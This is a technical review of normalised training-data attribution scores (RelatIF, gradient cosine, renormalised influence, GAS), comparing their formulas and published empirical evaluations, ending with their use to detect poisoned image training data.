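The cosine's statistical counterpart is the correlation between the losses on a training example and a test example. The method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) draws many random parameter vectors near the trained ones. Its raw score is the covariance of the two losses across these draws, apart from its sign, and examples whose loss varies a lot can dominate it. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation. If the parameters scatter around a minimum with a covariance proportional to $H^{-1}$, the covariance of the two losses is proportional to the influence function, to first order. The correlation then ranks training examples in the same order as ell-RelatIF.

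With very heavy damping, the two versions of RelatIF produce the same ranking. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows this for theta-RelatIF. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $H$, then $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the score becomes

$$\frac{g_{test}^T g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

This ranks training examples exactly as the gradient cosine does. The same approximation gives ell-RelatIF the same expression, up to a constant factor. The gradient cosine is therefore RelatIF without the curvature matrix, and the choice of damping determines how closely a RelatIF ranking matches the gradient cosine ranking.

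### The seven points again

In the regression, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are identical if the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1. For the test point $(3, 3)$, the two corrections give:

| $x$ | Length of parameter change | theta-RelatIF | Root of self-influence | ell-RelatIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.25 | −1.00 | 1.80 | −0.69 |
| −2 | 1.12 | −0.45 | 1.41 | −0.35 |
| −1 | 1.03 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
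| 0 (faulty) | 6.00 | −1.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The training point at $x = 3$, which is identical to the test point, now has the most positive score and also the largest in magnitude. The faulty point's score has shrunk from −6 to −1. That point still ranks as the most harmful, although under theta-RelatIF it ties with the point at $x = -3$.

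For other test points $(t, t)$ on the line $y = x$, the faulty point has the largest raw score in magnitude whenever $|t|$ is below about 6.7. Under ell-RelatIF, its score is the largest in magnitude only when $|t|$ is below 0.47, and under theta-RelatIF only when $|t|$ is below 0.12. In Barshan and colleagues' illustration with two classes of points in a plane, the region that the outlier dominates also shrinks but does not disappear, and 65 other examples dominate parts of the rest.

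The two versions can disagree about which correct point is most relevant. For the test point $(1, 1)$, ell-RelatIF ranks the identical training point first, with a score of 1.12. Theta-RelatIF gives that point 1.21 but gives the point at $x = 3$ a higher score of 1.40. Ell-RelatIF uses the cosine between the training and test gradients, which is at its maximum when they are identical. Theta-RelatIF compares the test gradient with the parameter change from a training example. Even for an identical example, this change usually points in a different direction from the gradient, because $H^{-1}$ scales each direction differently.

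Theta-RelatIF also depends on the units of the parameters. Recording the regression's inputs in units ten times as large, so that they run from −0.3 to 0.3, changes the fitted slope from 1 to 10 but leaves every prediction the same. The theta-RelatIF score of the training point identical to $(3, 3)$ falls from 2.60 to 0.43, below the 0.65 of the point originally at $x = 1$, and the faulty point again has the score with the largest magnitude, −1. The ell-RelatIF scores do not change.

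Neural networks have a similar ambiguity. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, multiplying one layer's parameters by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. Distances between parameter vectors do change, so theta-RelatIF can rank the training examples differently for two networks that behave identically. Without damping, ell-RelatIF ranks them the same way for both networks, so it is better founded. The difference may not matter much in practice, since Barshan and colleagues found that both versions returned visually similar images.

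### What happens to the residual

RelatIF removes one of the two reasons why mislabelled examples score highly. In a model with a single output, the gradient of an example is its residual times a vector that depends only on its input. For linear regression, ell-RelatIF becomes

$$\frac{r_{test} \, r_i \; x_{test}^T H^{-1} x_i}{|r_i| \, \sqrt{x_i^T H^{-1} x_i}} = r_{test} \; \text{sign}(r_i) \; \frac{x_{test}^T H^{-1} x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^T H^{-1} x_i}}$$

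The size of the training residual cancels, leaving only its sign. Theta-RelatIF has the same property, because $\|H^{-1} g_i\|$ is also proportional to $|r_i|$. In the previous section's two-class example, the mislabelled copy's raw score was −99 times that of the correctly labelled original. With RelatIF, the ratio is −1.

Tailor and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton matrix to carry out this cancellation for any model with one output, and conclude that the normalised score does not depend on the label. They offer this to explain why RelatIF selects fewer outliers and mislabelled examples. The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the square root of a squared residual is its absolute value. The normalised score therefore keeps the residual's sign, which depends on whether the label lies above or below the prediction.

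Both versions of RelatIF divide the influence score by a positive number, so neither can change its sign and turn a helpful example into a harmful one, or the reverse. In the regression, the fitted line passes through 1 at $x = 0$, below the test point $(0, 2)$. More weight on any correct training point would pull the line down there, and only the faulty point pulls it up. The faulty point's raw score is 6, while every correct point scores −1. After the correction, the faulty point scores 1 under both versions. The correct points range from −0.89 to −0.55 under ell-RelatIF and from −0.97 to −0.80 under theta-RelatIF.

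The faulty point is therefore still the top helpful example, and the only one with a positive score. For the test point $(3, 5)$, also above the line, some correct points have positive scores too, but the faulty point still ranks first under ell-RelatIF, with a score of 1 against 0.69, and ties for first under theta-RelatIF. The ranking is correct in these cases, since the faulty label does bring the prediction closer to the test label, but a user who looks only at the most helpful examples will still see a mislabelled one first.

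Cancelling the residual also leaves open how to treat unusual inputs. Tailor and colleagues propose a score that measures how much more uncertain a prediction would become without a given training example. For a single example, it resembles a squared version of RelatIF and contains no residual. But Ell-RelatIF divides by a quantity that grows with the example's leverage, while their score divides by one that shrinks with it, much like the factor $1/(1-h_i)$ in rescaled influence functions. A correctly labelled outlier can therefore rank low under Ell-RelatIF and high under their score, even though both are label-free.

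### Classifiers with many classes

With more than two classes, RelatIF removes the length of the error but keeps its direction. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient is $(p - y)\phi^T$, the error times the features. Without a curvature matrix, the cosine of two such gradients splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g_{test}, g_i) = \cos(p_{test} - y_{test}, \; p_i - y_i) \; \cos(\phi_{test}, \phi_i)$$

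The first factor compares the errors, and the second compares the network's representations of the inputs. With two classes, every error is a multiple of $(1, -1)$, so the first factor is just a sign, 1 or −1.

With more classes, the first factor depends on which classes the model confuses. Suppose a training photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" and the model is almost certain that it shows a dog. The error is close to $+1$ for "dog", $-1$ for "cat" and 0 for every other class. For a correctly labelled test photograph of a dog, with the model's remaining probability all on "cat", the errors have a cosine of −1. If the remaining probability is on "horse" instead, the cosine is −0.5. For a truck that the model partly mistakes for a car, the cosine is 0, so the mislabelled dog is irrelevant, however long its gradient. The mislabelled dog is most helpful for photographs of cats that the model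 partly mistakes for dogs, provided that their features are also similar.

In general, a curvature matrix mixes the two factors. They separate again, each with its own inner product, if the layer's matrix is a product of one matrix for the errors and one for the features, as in the K-FAC approximation described below.

### Support vectors

Barshan and colleagues work out a case in which the size of the error never matters, even before RelatIF's correction. A support-vector machine separates two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, with a linear boundary in a feature space and tries to keep every example at least a set distance from the boundary, called the margin. The soft-margin version lets examples break this rule, with a penalty that grows linearly with the size of the violation. Examples that are misclassified or within the margin are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary,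 so all other training examples have an influence score of zero.

Let the kernel $K(x, x')$ be the inner product of two inputs in the feature space. For support vectors, the influence function and ell-RelatIF rank examples by

$$y_i \, y_{test} \, K(x_i, x_{test}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{y_i \, y_{test} \, K(x_i, x_{test})}{\sqrt{K(x_i, x_i)}}$$

Because the loss is linear, being far on the wrong side of the boundary gives a support vector no larger a gradient than being just inside the margin. The correction therefore only scales every training example to unit length in the feature space. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, $K(x, x) = 1$ for every input, so ell-RelatIF changes nothing. Any mislabelled support vector that ranks highly under such a model does so because it resembles the test example, and normalisation cannot change its rank.

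### The cost of the denominator

RelatIF takes more computation than the influence function because it needs a separate denominator for every training example. The influence function needs only one inverse calculation per test example, for the vector $s_{test} = H^{-1} g_{test}$, which *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats as a representation of the example. RelatIF's numerator can use the same vector, but its denominator, whether $\|H^{-1} g_i\|$ or $\sqrt{I(i,i)}$, requires $H^{-1} g_i$ or an equivalent calculation for each training example. For ten test examples and 50,000 training examples, the number of inverse calculations rises from 10 to 50,010.

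Barshan and colleagues reduced this computation with block-diagonal approximations of the curvature matrix, which ignore interactions between blocks of parameters, typically the layers of a network. With ten blocks of equal size, inverting each block separately takes about a hundredth of the operations needed to invert the whole matrix. Their approximations mostly follow K-FAC, the predecessor of EK-FAC. K-FAC also replaces each block with a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and the two small matrices have two million between them.

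The RelatIF experiments used denominators computed in advance and $s_{test}$ for the numerators. If the numerator and denominator use different approximations of the curvature, the result is no longer an exact cosine, and the mismatch may rank some examples too high or too low. The networks were also small. The convolutional network had 24,234 parameters, and the experiment with a recurrent network that classified surnames by language used only its last layer.

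The denominators do not depend on the test example, so they can be calculated once and reused for all later queries, and they add only one stored number per training example. Calculating them still takes substantial computation for large training sets. According to *LoRIF* (2026), an earlier method called LoGRA compresses each gradient to $D$ numbers and applies the inverse curvature matrix only to the $N_q$ test gradients, which takes on the order of $D^2 N_q$ operations. Doing the same for $N$ training gradients would take on the order of $D^2 N$ operations, and $N$ may be millions of times larger than $N_q$.

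*LoRIF* approximates the curvature with a small number $r$ of directions and already projects every training gradient onto them, which takes computation proportional to $rD$ per gradient. Computing self-influence requires little more than these projections and the length of each gradient, so the denominator of ell-RelatIF should add little computation to such a method.

### Cook's "local influence"

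Statisticians had used the term "local influence" in another sense long before RelatIF. For Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, "local" refers to the size of the change to the data or the model. Slightly changing an example's weight reveals its local influence, while deleting it altogether is a global change. (A 1984 report by Cook with the same title had still classed deletion measures as local.)

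Cook compares two points in a regression, where deleting either one would change the fit by the same amount. One has a leverage of 0.95 and a small residual, and the other has a leverage of 0.01 and a large residual. His measure of local influence is 0.02 for the first and 6.9 for the second. Modestly reducing the high-leverage point's weight hardly changes the fit, because the point still pulls the line close to it.

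Cook's measure is the curvature of a graph of how far the fit moves, measured by the original log-likelihood, as the weights on the examples change. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, his general formula for a single example reduces to $\tfrac{2}{n} I(i,i)$, which is the square of the denominator of ell-RelatIF up to a constant. Cook treats this as local influence because he uses "local" for a small change in weight, while Barshan and colleagues treat it as global because they use "local" for an effect on a single prediction.

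Machine learning researchers also use "local influence" in Cook's sense. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the decisions of workers at a child-abuse hotline. They used Cook's method to estimate how each prediction would change if all of one worker's cases counted slightly more. A prediction that depended heavily on one worker's cases was weak evidence that the workers agreed.

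## Do the corrected scores give better explanations?

RelatIF returns examples that look more relevant than those the influence function returns, and it repeats the same examples across test inputs less often. Barshan and colleagues did not test whether these examples help people understand a model. In independent comparisons, scores that remove the effect of gradient length mostly did better, but the gradient cosine, which needs no curvature matrix, usually matched or beat RelatIF.

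### Fewer repeats and fewer outliers

Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a small convolutional network on CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The models classified 92% and 73% of the test images correctly. For each of 10,000 test images, the researchers listed the training examples with the most positive scores, then counted how many different examples appeared across all the lists. They also recorded the probability the model gave to each listed example's own label. A low probability means a high loss, which is typical of outliers and mislabelled examples.

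| Data and score | Distinct examples, top 1 | Distinct examples, top 5 | Mean probability, top 1 | Mean probability, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, influence function | 2,704 | 4,984 | 0.168 | 0.268 |
| MNIST, theta-RelatIF | 8,582 | 29,317 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| MNIST, ell-RelatIF | 8,776 | 30,431 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR10, influence function | 2,279 | 4,869 | 0.431 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR10, theta-RelatIF | 8,264 | 26,381 | 0.918 | 0.910 |
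| CIFAR10, ell-RelatIF | 8,336 | 26,550 | 0.931 | 0.920 |

The top-5 lists have 50,000 places in total. On CIFAR10, the influence function's lists contained 4,869 distinct examples, so each appeared about ten times on average, compared with about twice for RelatIF. On MNIST, the influence function's top examples had a mean probability of 0.168, so the model probably misclassifies most of them.

These results confirm that RelatIF works as designed, but they provide little evidence about relevance. If we picked five training images at random for every CIFAR10 test image, the lists would contain about 31,600 distinct examples, more than with either version of RelatIF. We can therefore use a count of distinct examples to detect that a few examples dominate, but not to judge whether their replacements are better. Some repetition may be appropriate, since a very typical photograph of a dog could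 be a good explanation for many predictions of "dog".

The formula also nearly guarantees the rise in probability. RelatIF removes the advantage that a large error gives an example, and a reasonably accurate model has small errors on most of its training examples. On MNIST, random selection would also return mostly well-fitted examples. On CIFAR10, RelatIF may even select easy examples more often than random selection would, because a mean probability of 0.92 seems high for a network that gets more than a quarter of the test images wrong. Barshan and colleagues do not report the mean probability over the whole training set, which would show whether it does.

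### Retraining without the top example

Barshan and colleagues also checked the scores by retraining. For each of 100 randomly chosen MNIST test images, they removed the most helpful training example and retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed. They then measured how much the loss on the test image rose, how far the parameters moved and how much the losses on the training set changed (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). For comparison, they repeated the test but removed each test image's nearest neighbour instead, the training image with the most similar pixels. The table gives means and standard errors.

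| Top example chosen by | Rise in test loss | Parameter change | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| theta-RelatIF | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| ell-RelatIF | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

Removing RelatIF's top example raised the test loss about 80% as much as removing the influence function's top example, but had only about a tenth of the effect on the model as a whole. This is the paper's best evidence that RelatIF finds examples with a real effect on the prediction, because the formula does not guarantee a large absolute effect.

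The averages are noisy, however. With 100 test images, a standard error of 0.0028 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.028, more than three times the mean, so a few images probably account for most of the average rise in test loss. Barshan and colleagues also divided the rise in test loss by the parameter change for each image. The mean ratio was 0.311 ± 0.167 for the influence function, 0.459 ± 0.226 for theta-RelatIF and 0.475 ± 0.229 for ell-RelatIF, so RelatIF's advantage is a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the averages in the table gives a factor of roughly eight, but that figure depends heavily on the few images with large changes.

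Given these standard errors, even the factor of 1.5 could be due to chance. All the methods used the same 100 test images, so comparing them image by image might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Theta-RelatIF is also designed to maximise this ratio, so a higher value mainly confirms that its approximation works on a simple convex model. The nearest neighbours had an average ratio of 0.304, about the same as the influence function's.

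### Surnames and nearest neighbours

Barshan and colleagues' most striking example comes from the recurrent network that predicts a surname's language. Trained on 20,000 surnames from 18 languages, the network correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six training examples that the influence function ranked most helpful were Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". RelatIF's top six were all Russian names ending in "kov", such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov".

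RelatIF's examples can also suggest why a prediction is wrong. When the CIFAR10 network misclassified a red truck as a car, RelatIF returned several red cars of a similar shape. In another case, the network classified an image as a bird but also gave "plane" a high probability. Barshan and colleagues retrieved the top examples for each label, compared them with the image and concluded that it showed a plane.

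The researchers selected these cases themselves, and a search for similar spellings would also find surnames ending in "kov". They therefore checked whether RelatIF just finds similar inputs by comparing its lists of 1 to 20 examples with the nearest neighbours. The overlap was 26% to 35% on MNIST and 2.6% to 5.6% on CIFAR10. The influence function's lists overlapped with the nearest neighbours by 1.3% to 2.7% on MNIST and 0.67% to 1.24% on CIFAR10.

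RelatIF clearly does more than compare pixels. In the CIFAR10 examples the paper shows, the nearest neighbours by pixel distance have similar colours and layouts but depict different things, while the images RelatIF selects belong to the right class. But pixel distance is a weak baseline for photographs. Later studies used a stronger one, which compares the network's internal representations of the images.

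### Same class and same hidden subclass

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimal requirements for a score that explains a prediction by showing similar training examples.

The first requirement is that the score must depend on the model. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples for each test example twice, once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters were random. The rank correlation between the two lists should be close to zero. The influence function, RelatIF and the gradient-based scores without a curvature matrix all met this requirement. Measures that compare only the raw inputs had a correlation of 1, because they ignore the model. However, the requirement is easy to meet, since even a score that ranked examples at random would meet it.

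The same-class test checks whether the top training example has the label the model predicts for the test example. Hanawa and colleagues argue that users would find a picture of a dog nonsensical as a justification for the prediction "cat".

For the subclass test, *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* merged the original classes at random into two groups and trained a new model to tell only the groups apart. If cats and trucks are both in group A, a truck chosen to explain a photograph of a cat has the right label but fails the test because its original class is different. The paper used only test examples that the model classified correctly. It grouped the classes at random to avoid favouring scores that suit one particular taxonomy.

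*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) reuses both tests and gives the expected result of a random ranking as $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. This is 0.10 for MNIST and CIFAR10.

Hanawa and colleagues used six datasets. Besides MNIST and CIFAR10, these were questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, news headlines sorted by topic, and two tables of measurements, one describing vehicles and the other small regions of images. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, plus a larger network for CIFAR10 on which the influence function took too long to compute. They trained on random subsets, such as 5,000 images for CIFAR10, drew 500 test examples and repeated the procedure ten times. The average success rates were:

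| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| ell-RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | 0.888 | 0.636 |

Normalising by length helped both with and without a curvature matrix. It roughly doubled the influence function's success rates and raised the gradient dot product's success rate on the same-class test to almost 1. But the cosine between the network's last-layer representations, which uses no gradients, beat RelatIF on the same-class test and nearly matched it on the subclass test.

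For a headline about John Kerry widening his lead in California, for example, the influence function returned a sports headline about the death of a Greek judoka. RelatIF returned one about Yasser Arafat's medical records, which at least belongs to the same category, world news. The gradient cosine and a plain comparison of the words in the headlines both returned the same headline, about a poll that put George W. Bush two points ahead of Kerry.

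### How long gradients cause the failures

Hanawa and colleagues attribute the failures to vector length, because a long vector can outweigh a poor match in direction. They measured the length of $H^{-1/2} g_i$ for each training example, since the influence score is the dot product of this vector and $H^{-1/2} g_{test}$. With the small network on CIFAR10, very few training images had extremely long vectors, but the examples with the highest influence scores were all among them, and the same few came first for test images from different classes.

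The gradient cosine gets a near-perfect result on the same-class test because its formula favours examples with the same label, whether or not they are relevant in any other way. In a logistic regression, one of its two factors is the cosine between the two examples' errors. An example's error is negative for its labelled class and positive for all other classes, so this cosine is always at least zero when the labels match but can be negative when they differ.

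Hanawa and colleagues found that the cosine of the errors alone did about as well as chance on the subclass test, so that test is the more informative one. The gradient cosine's lead over RelatIF is smaller on it, 0.753 against 0.659.

### RelatIF's poor results on CIFAR10

The results behind the averages differ greatly between datasets. On the two text datasets, RelatIF's success rate on the same-class test was between 0.96 and 1.00. On CIFAR10 it was 0.12 for the small network and 0.13 for the logistic regression, barely better than chance. These low rates are hard to reconcile with the visually similar images that Barshan and colleagues obtained on the same dataset.

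The choice of curvature matrix seems to account for most of the discrepancy. Hanawa and colleagues computed RelatIF with the Hessian. In their appendix they also tested the same cosine with the Fisher matrix, which they present as a repair of a different method. Since Barshan and colleagues derived ell-RelatIF with the Fisher matrix, this variant is closer to the original definition. It did far better on CIFAR10:

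| Score | Network, same class | Network, subclass | Logistic regression, same class | Logistic regression, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ell-RelatIF with Hessian | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| ell-RelatIF with Fisher matrix | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.71 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.99 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

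RelatIF with the Fisher matrix averages 0.96 for the same class and 0.71 for the same subclass across the twelve combinations of model and dataset on which it was tested. Gradient cosine averages 1.00 and 0.77 on the same twelve. Using the Fisher matrix therefore removes most of RelatIF's deficit.

For logistic regression, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss and the Fisher matrix are mathematically identical, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.99 must come from how Hanawa and colleagues calculated or inverted them. They may have used different amounts of damping, for example, or estimated the Fisher matrix with the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. A poor result for RelatIF may therefore be due more to the implementation than to the idea of normalising.

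Barshan and colleagues' convincing CIFAR10 examples may also be partly due to their choice of damping and approximations. They used a damping constant of 0.1 for CIFAR10 and approximations that mostly follow K-FAC, which is based on the Fisher matrix. Heavy damping brings RelatIF closer to the gradient cosine.

The gradient-based scores did poorly on CIFAR10's hidden subclasses. With the larger network, the gradient cosine reached 0.54, while the cosine between the representations from all hidden layers reached 0.71. With the small network, no score exceeded 0.50. The small network may be partly responsible, because training it to separate two groups does little to make it keep the original classes apart. When Hanawa and colleagues plotted the networks' internal representations, the subclasses formed fairly clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR10. They also applied a stricter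 version of the test, in which all the top ten examples must share the test image's hidden subclass. With small networks, the gradient cosine passed for 86% of MNIST test images and 1% of CIFAR10 test images.

### Plausible examples and real causes

A training example from the predicted class is a plausible explanation, but the shared class doesn't show that the example caused the prediction. A method that returned a random training example with the predicted label would get a perfect score on the same-class test without measuring any example's effect on the model.

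A correct explanation can also fail the same-class test. Training images of dogs helped one of the networks that Koh and Liang examined recognise a photograph of a fish. If deleting those images would have weakened the prediction, a faithful explanation should include them, but the test counts them as errors.

Hanawa and colleagues defend the tests as minimal requirements for explanations that users will accept. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A user who sees a frog offered as the reason for classifying a cat as an animal may conclude that the model is faulty and ignore a correct prediction. That risk is a good reason to avoid odd-looking examples in a product for the public, but a weaker reason to prefer one influence score over another if the aim is to find out what the model learned from its data.

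### Language tasks

Some experiments in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) come closer to testing causes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). For most comparisons, they computed the scores from the last layer only, because scoring a single test sentence with the top five layers took about five minutes.

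Models trained on entailment often learn a shortcut. If two sentences share many words, the model predicts that one follows from the other, even when it does not. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected test pairs that their model got wrong in this way. Training pairs with a lot of shared words are the probable cause of such errors, so a good score should rank them highly. The average word overlap in the top ten training pairs was:

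| Ranking | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 |
| Influence function | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.44 |
| ell-RelatIF | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.56 |
| Distance between BERT's representations | 0.57 |

Here normalisation helped to expose a flaw in the model, which is a better argument for using it than that its examples look tidier. But a simple search for training pairs with similar internal representations did just as well.

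In another experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples for each of 50 test examples, retrained the model and measured how far the probability of its original prediction fell. A larger fall means that the removed examples mattered more. With 500 examples removed, the results were:

| Ranking | Fall in probability, film reviews | Fall in probability, entailment |
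|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Influence function | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ell-RelatIF | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Normalisation made almost no difference on film reviews, and on entailment the unnormalised scores found examples that mattered more. When only 50 examples were removed, RelatIF did slightly better than the influence function on both tasks. It produced a fall of 0.07 against 0.05 on film reviews, and 0.07 against 0.04 on entailment. However, random removal produced falls of about 0.03 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of around 0.02. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the normalised scores more consistent overall, but these figures don't show a clear advantage.

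Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used each training example as its own test example and checked whether it came first in its own ranking. On the film reviews, it did so in 95.8% of cases with RelatIF and in 0.01% with the influence function, which is about one of the 6,920 training sentences. They attribute the failures to a few training examples with very long gradients that rank at the top for any test example. The one sentence that came first for itself is probably the one with the longest gradient.

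RelatIF is almost certain to pass this test, because no cosine can be higher than that of a vector with itself. After the researchers deleted a random word from each test sentence, RelatIF still found the original 65.0% of the time. On entailment, where they deleted a word from both sentences of each pair, it found the original pair 32.6% of the time. The influence function is not necessarily wrong when it fails the test, because a different training sentence may affect the test sentence's loss more than its exact copy does.

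RelatIF ranked the training examples in a similar order to the gradient cosine, and the influence function ranked them in a similar order to the gradient dot product. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that the curvature matrix may therefore be unnecessary. But the similarity may partly result from their approximation. For the larger calculations, they used an iterative method with a large scaling factor to keep it stable, and if such a method stops early, its result stays close to the original gradient.

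### Larger image networks

There is little evidence from larger image networks. Balkytė's master's thesis, *Influence functions* (2022), compared the top three examples from the influence function and RelatIF for several models. RelatIF's examples were clearer for a small network trained on CIFAR10. For the much deeper EfficientNet and ResNet-50, she thought users would not easily understand the examples from either score. She judged the examples herself on a handful of test images, so this only suggests that the results for small networks may not carry over. RelatIF was also slow without further approximations, taking almost ten hours for one test image on ResNet-50, compared with about 14 minutes for the influence function.

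*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares the influence function with the gradient cosine for one test image. The gradient cosine's top ten examples look similar to the test image, while many of the influence function's top ten look like outliers. The paper derives the gradient cosine from RelatIF but does not test RelatIF itself.

The same paper describes an experiment in which the cause of an error is known. The researchers added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep and fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. For one such photograph, the gradient cosine ranked sheep with red squares as the most influential training examples. This is limited evidence for the method, because the square seems to have been on all the training sheep, so any method that returned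 sheep would also have returned the square. A map of which pixels in the training image affected the score was more informative, because it highlighted the square and not the animal.

### Evidence from users

Barshan and colleagues presented RelatIF as a way to give users more intuitive explanations, but they didn't test it with users and called for a large user study. They cite two user studies on explanation by example, both from 2019, before RelatIF was published. One showed people the most influential training examples and measured how this affected their trust in the model. Neither Hanawa and colleagues nor Pezeshkpour and colleagues involved users, and Balkytė relied on her own judgement. In all this work, the claim that normalised scores give better explanations depends on the researchers' impressions and on substitute measures such as class agreement.

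A user study would need to measure more than trust. Barshan and colleagues object to high-loss examples partly because they do not inspire confidence in the model, but a score that always returns typical, correctly labelled examples could make a bad model look as trustworthy as a good one. It would be more useful to measure whether the examples help people tell when a prediction is wrong. Barshan and colleagues tried to use examples this way with the bird that was probably a plane.

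## How are scores normalised in language models and in the search for poisoned data?

Researchers also use influence scores to find poisoned training data and to choose examples for fine-tuning. Most scores designed for these purposes divide by gradient lengths without using a curvature matrix, and several do so at more than one point in training.

### Influential examples with short gradients

Poisoned data are training examples that an attacker has added or altered to change a model's predictions on chosen inputs. Given one of these wrong predictions, an influence score should rank the poisoned examples first. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) found that the usual scores often fail to do so, because a model can fit poisoned examples so well that their gradients almost vanish. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a "low-loss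 penalty", which makes examples the model predicts confidently rank too low. It is the same fault that Barshan and colleagues had objected to when they noted that high-loss examples rank too high.

They demonstrated the penalty with a deliberately easy case. They added 150 MNIST images of the digit 0, labelled "airplane", to a clean training set of 10,000 CIFAR10 photographs of frogs and airplanes. A network trained only on the photographs classified new images of zeros almost at random. Networks trained on both sets always classified them as airplanes, so the added images clearly caused that prediction.

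Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks and, for each one, scored the training examples by their influence on a randomly chosen test zero. None of the four unnormalised methods they tried consistently ranked the added zeros among the top five examples, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs first. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every added example ranks above every clean one and about 0.015 for a random ranking. Normalising the scores multiplied this area by up to 25.

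The zeros resemble one another and look nothing like the photographs, so the networks learned them easily. Their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for models with a single output and common losses such as squared error or binary cross-entropy, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient with respect to that output.

The zeros' low scores may still accurately predict the effect of leave-one-out retraining. If one of 150 similar images were deleted, the network could learn the same thing from the other 149, so its prediction would hardly change. But someone looking for poisoned data wants to find the whole group. Normalisation works better for this because it ranks examples by gradient direction, even if each has little effect on its own.

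### Renormalised influence and GAS

Hammoudeh and Lowd replace every gradient in a score with a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. For the influence function, this gives

$$\frac{g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

apart from constants that do not affect the ranking. It is cheaper than RelatIF because the denominator needs no inverse curvature calculation.

Renormalised influence, however, keeps the factor $\|H^{-1}g_i\|/\|g_i\|$, so it is not a cosine. Theta-RelatIF divides by $\|H^{-1}g_i\|$, which leaves only an angle. The extra factor is large for gradients in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In the seven-point regression with the test point $(3, 3)$, renormalisation shrinks the faulty point's score from −6 to −1, but it gives the correct point at $x = 1$ a score of 1.24 and the training point identical to the test point only 1.03. The point at $x = 1$ scores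 higher because its gradient lies closer to the intercept direction, along which the loss curves less than along the slope.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's main method, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), normalises a version of TracIn that scores every training example at every saved checkpoint. With $t$ for the checkpoint, $\eta_t$ for the step size and $b$ for the number of examples in a training batch, the formula is

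$$\text{GAS}(i, test) = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b} \; \frac{(g_{test}^{(t)})^T g_i^{(t)}}{\|g_{test}^{(t)}\| \, \|g_i^{(t)}\|}$$

GAS is therefore a weighted sum of cosine similarities between gradients over training. The test gradient uses the label that the final model predicts, so the user does not need to know the true label.

Dividing by the length of the test gradient changes the ranking only when scores are summed over several checkpoints, because the length varies between checkpoints. It tends to be large early in training and when the model's prediction still differs from its final one, so those checkpoints could dominate the sum without the division.

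On the mixture of photographs and zeros, GAS did much better than normalised scores computed only from the final model. The final gradients of well-fitted examples are tiny, and scaling them up does not recover information from earlier in training, when the model was still learning those examples.

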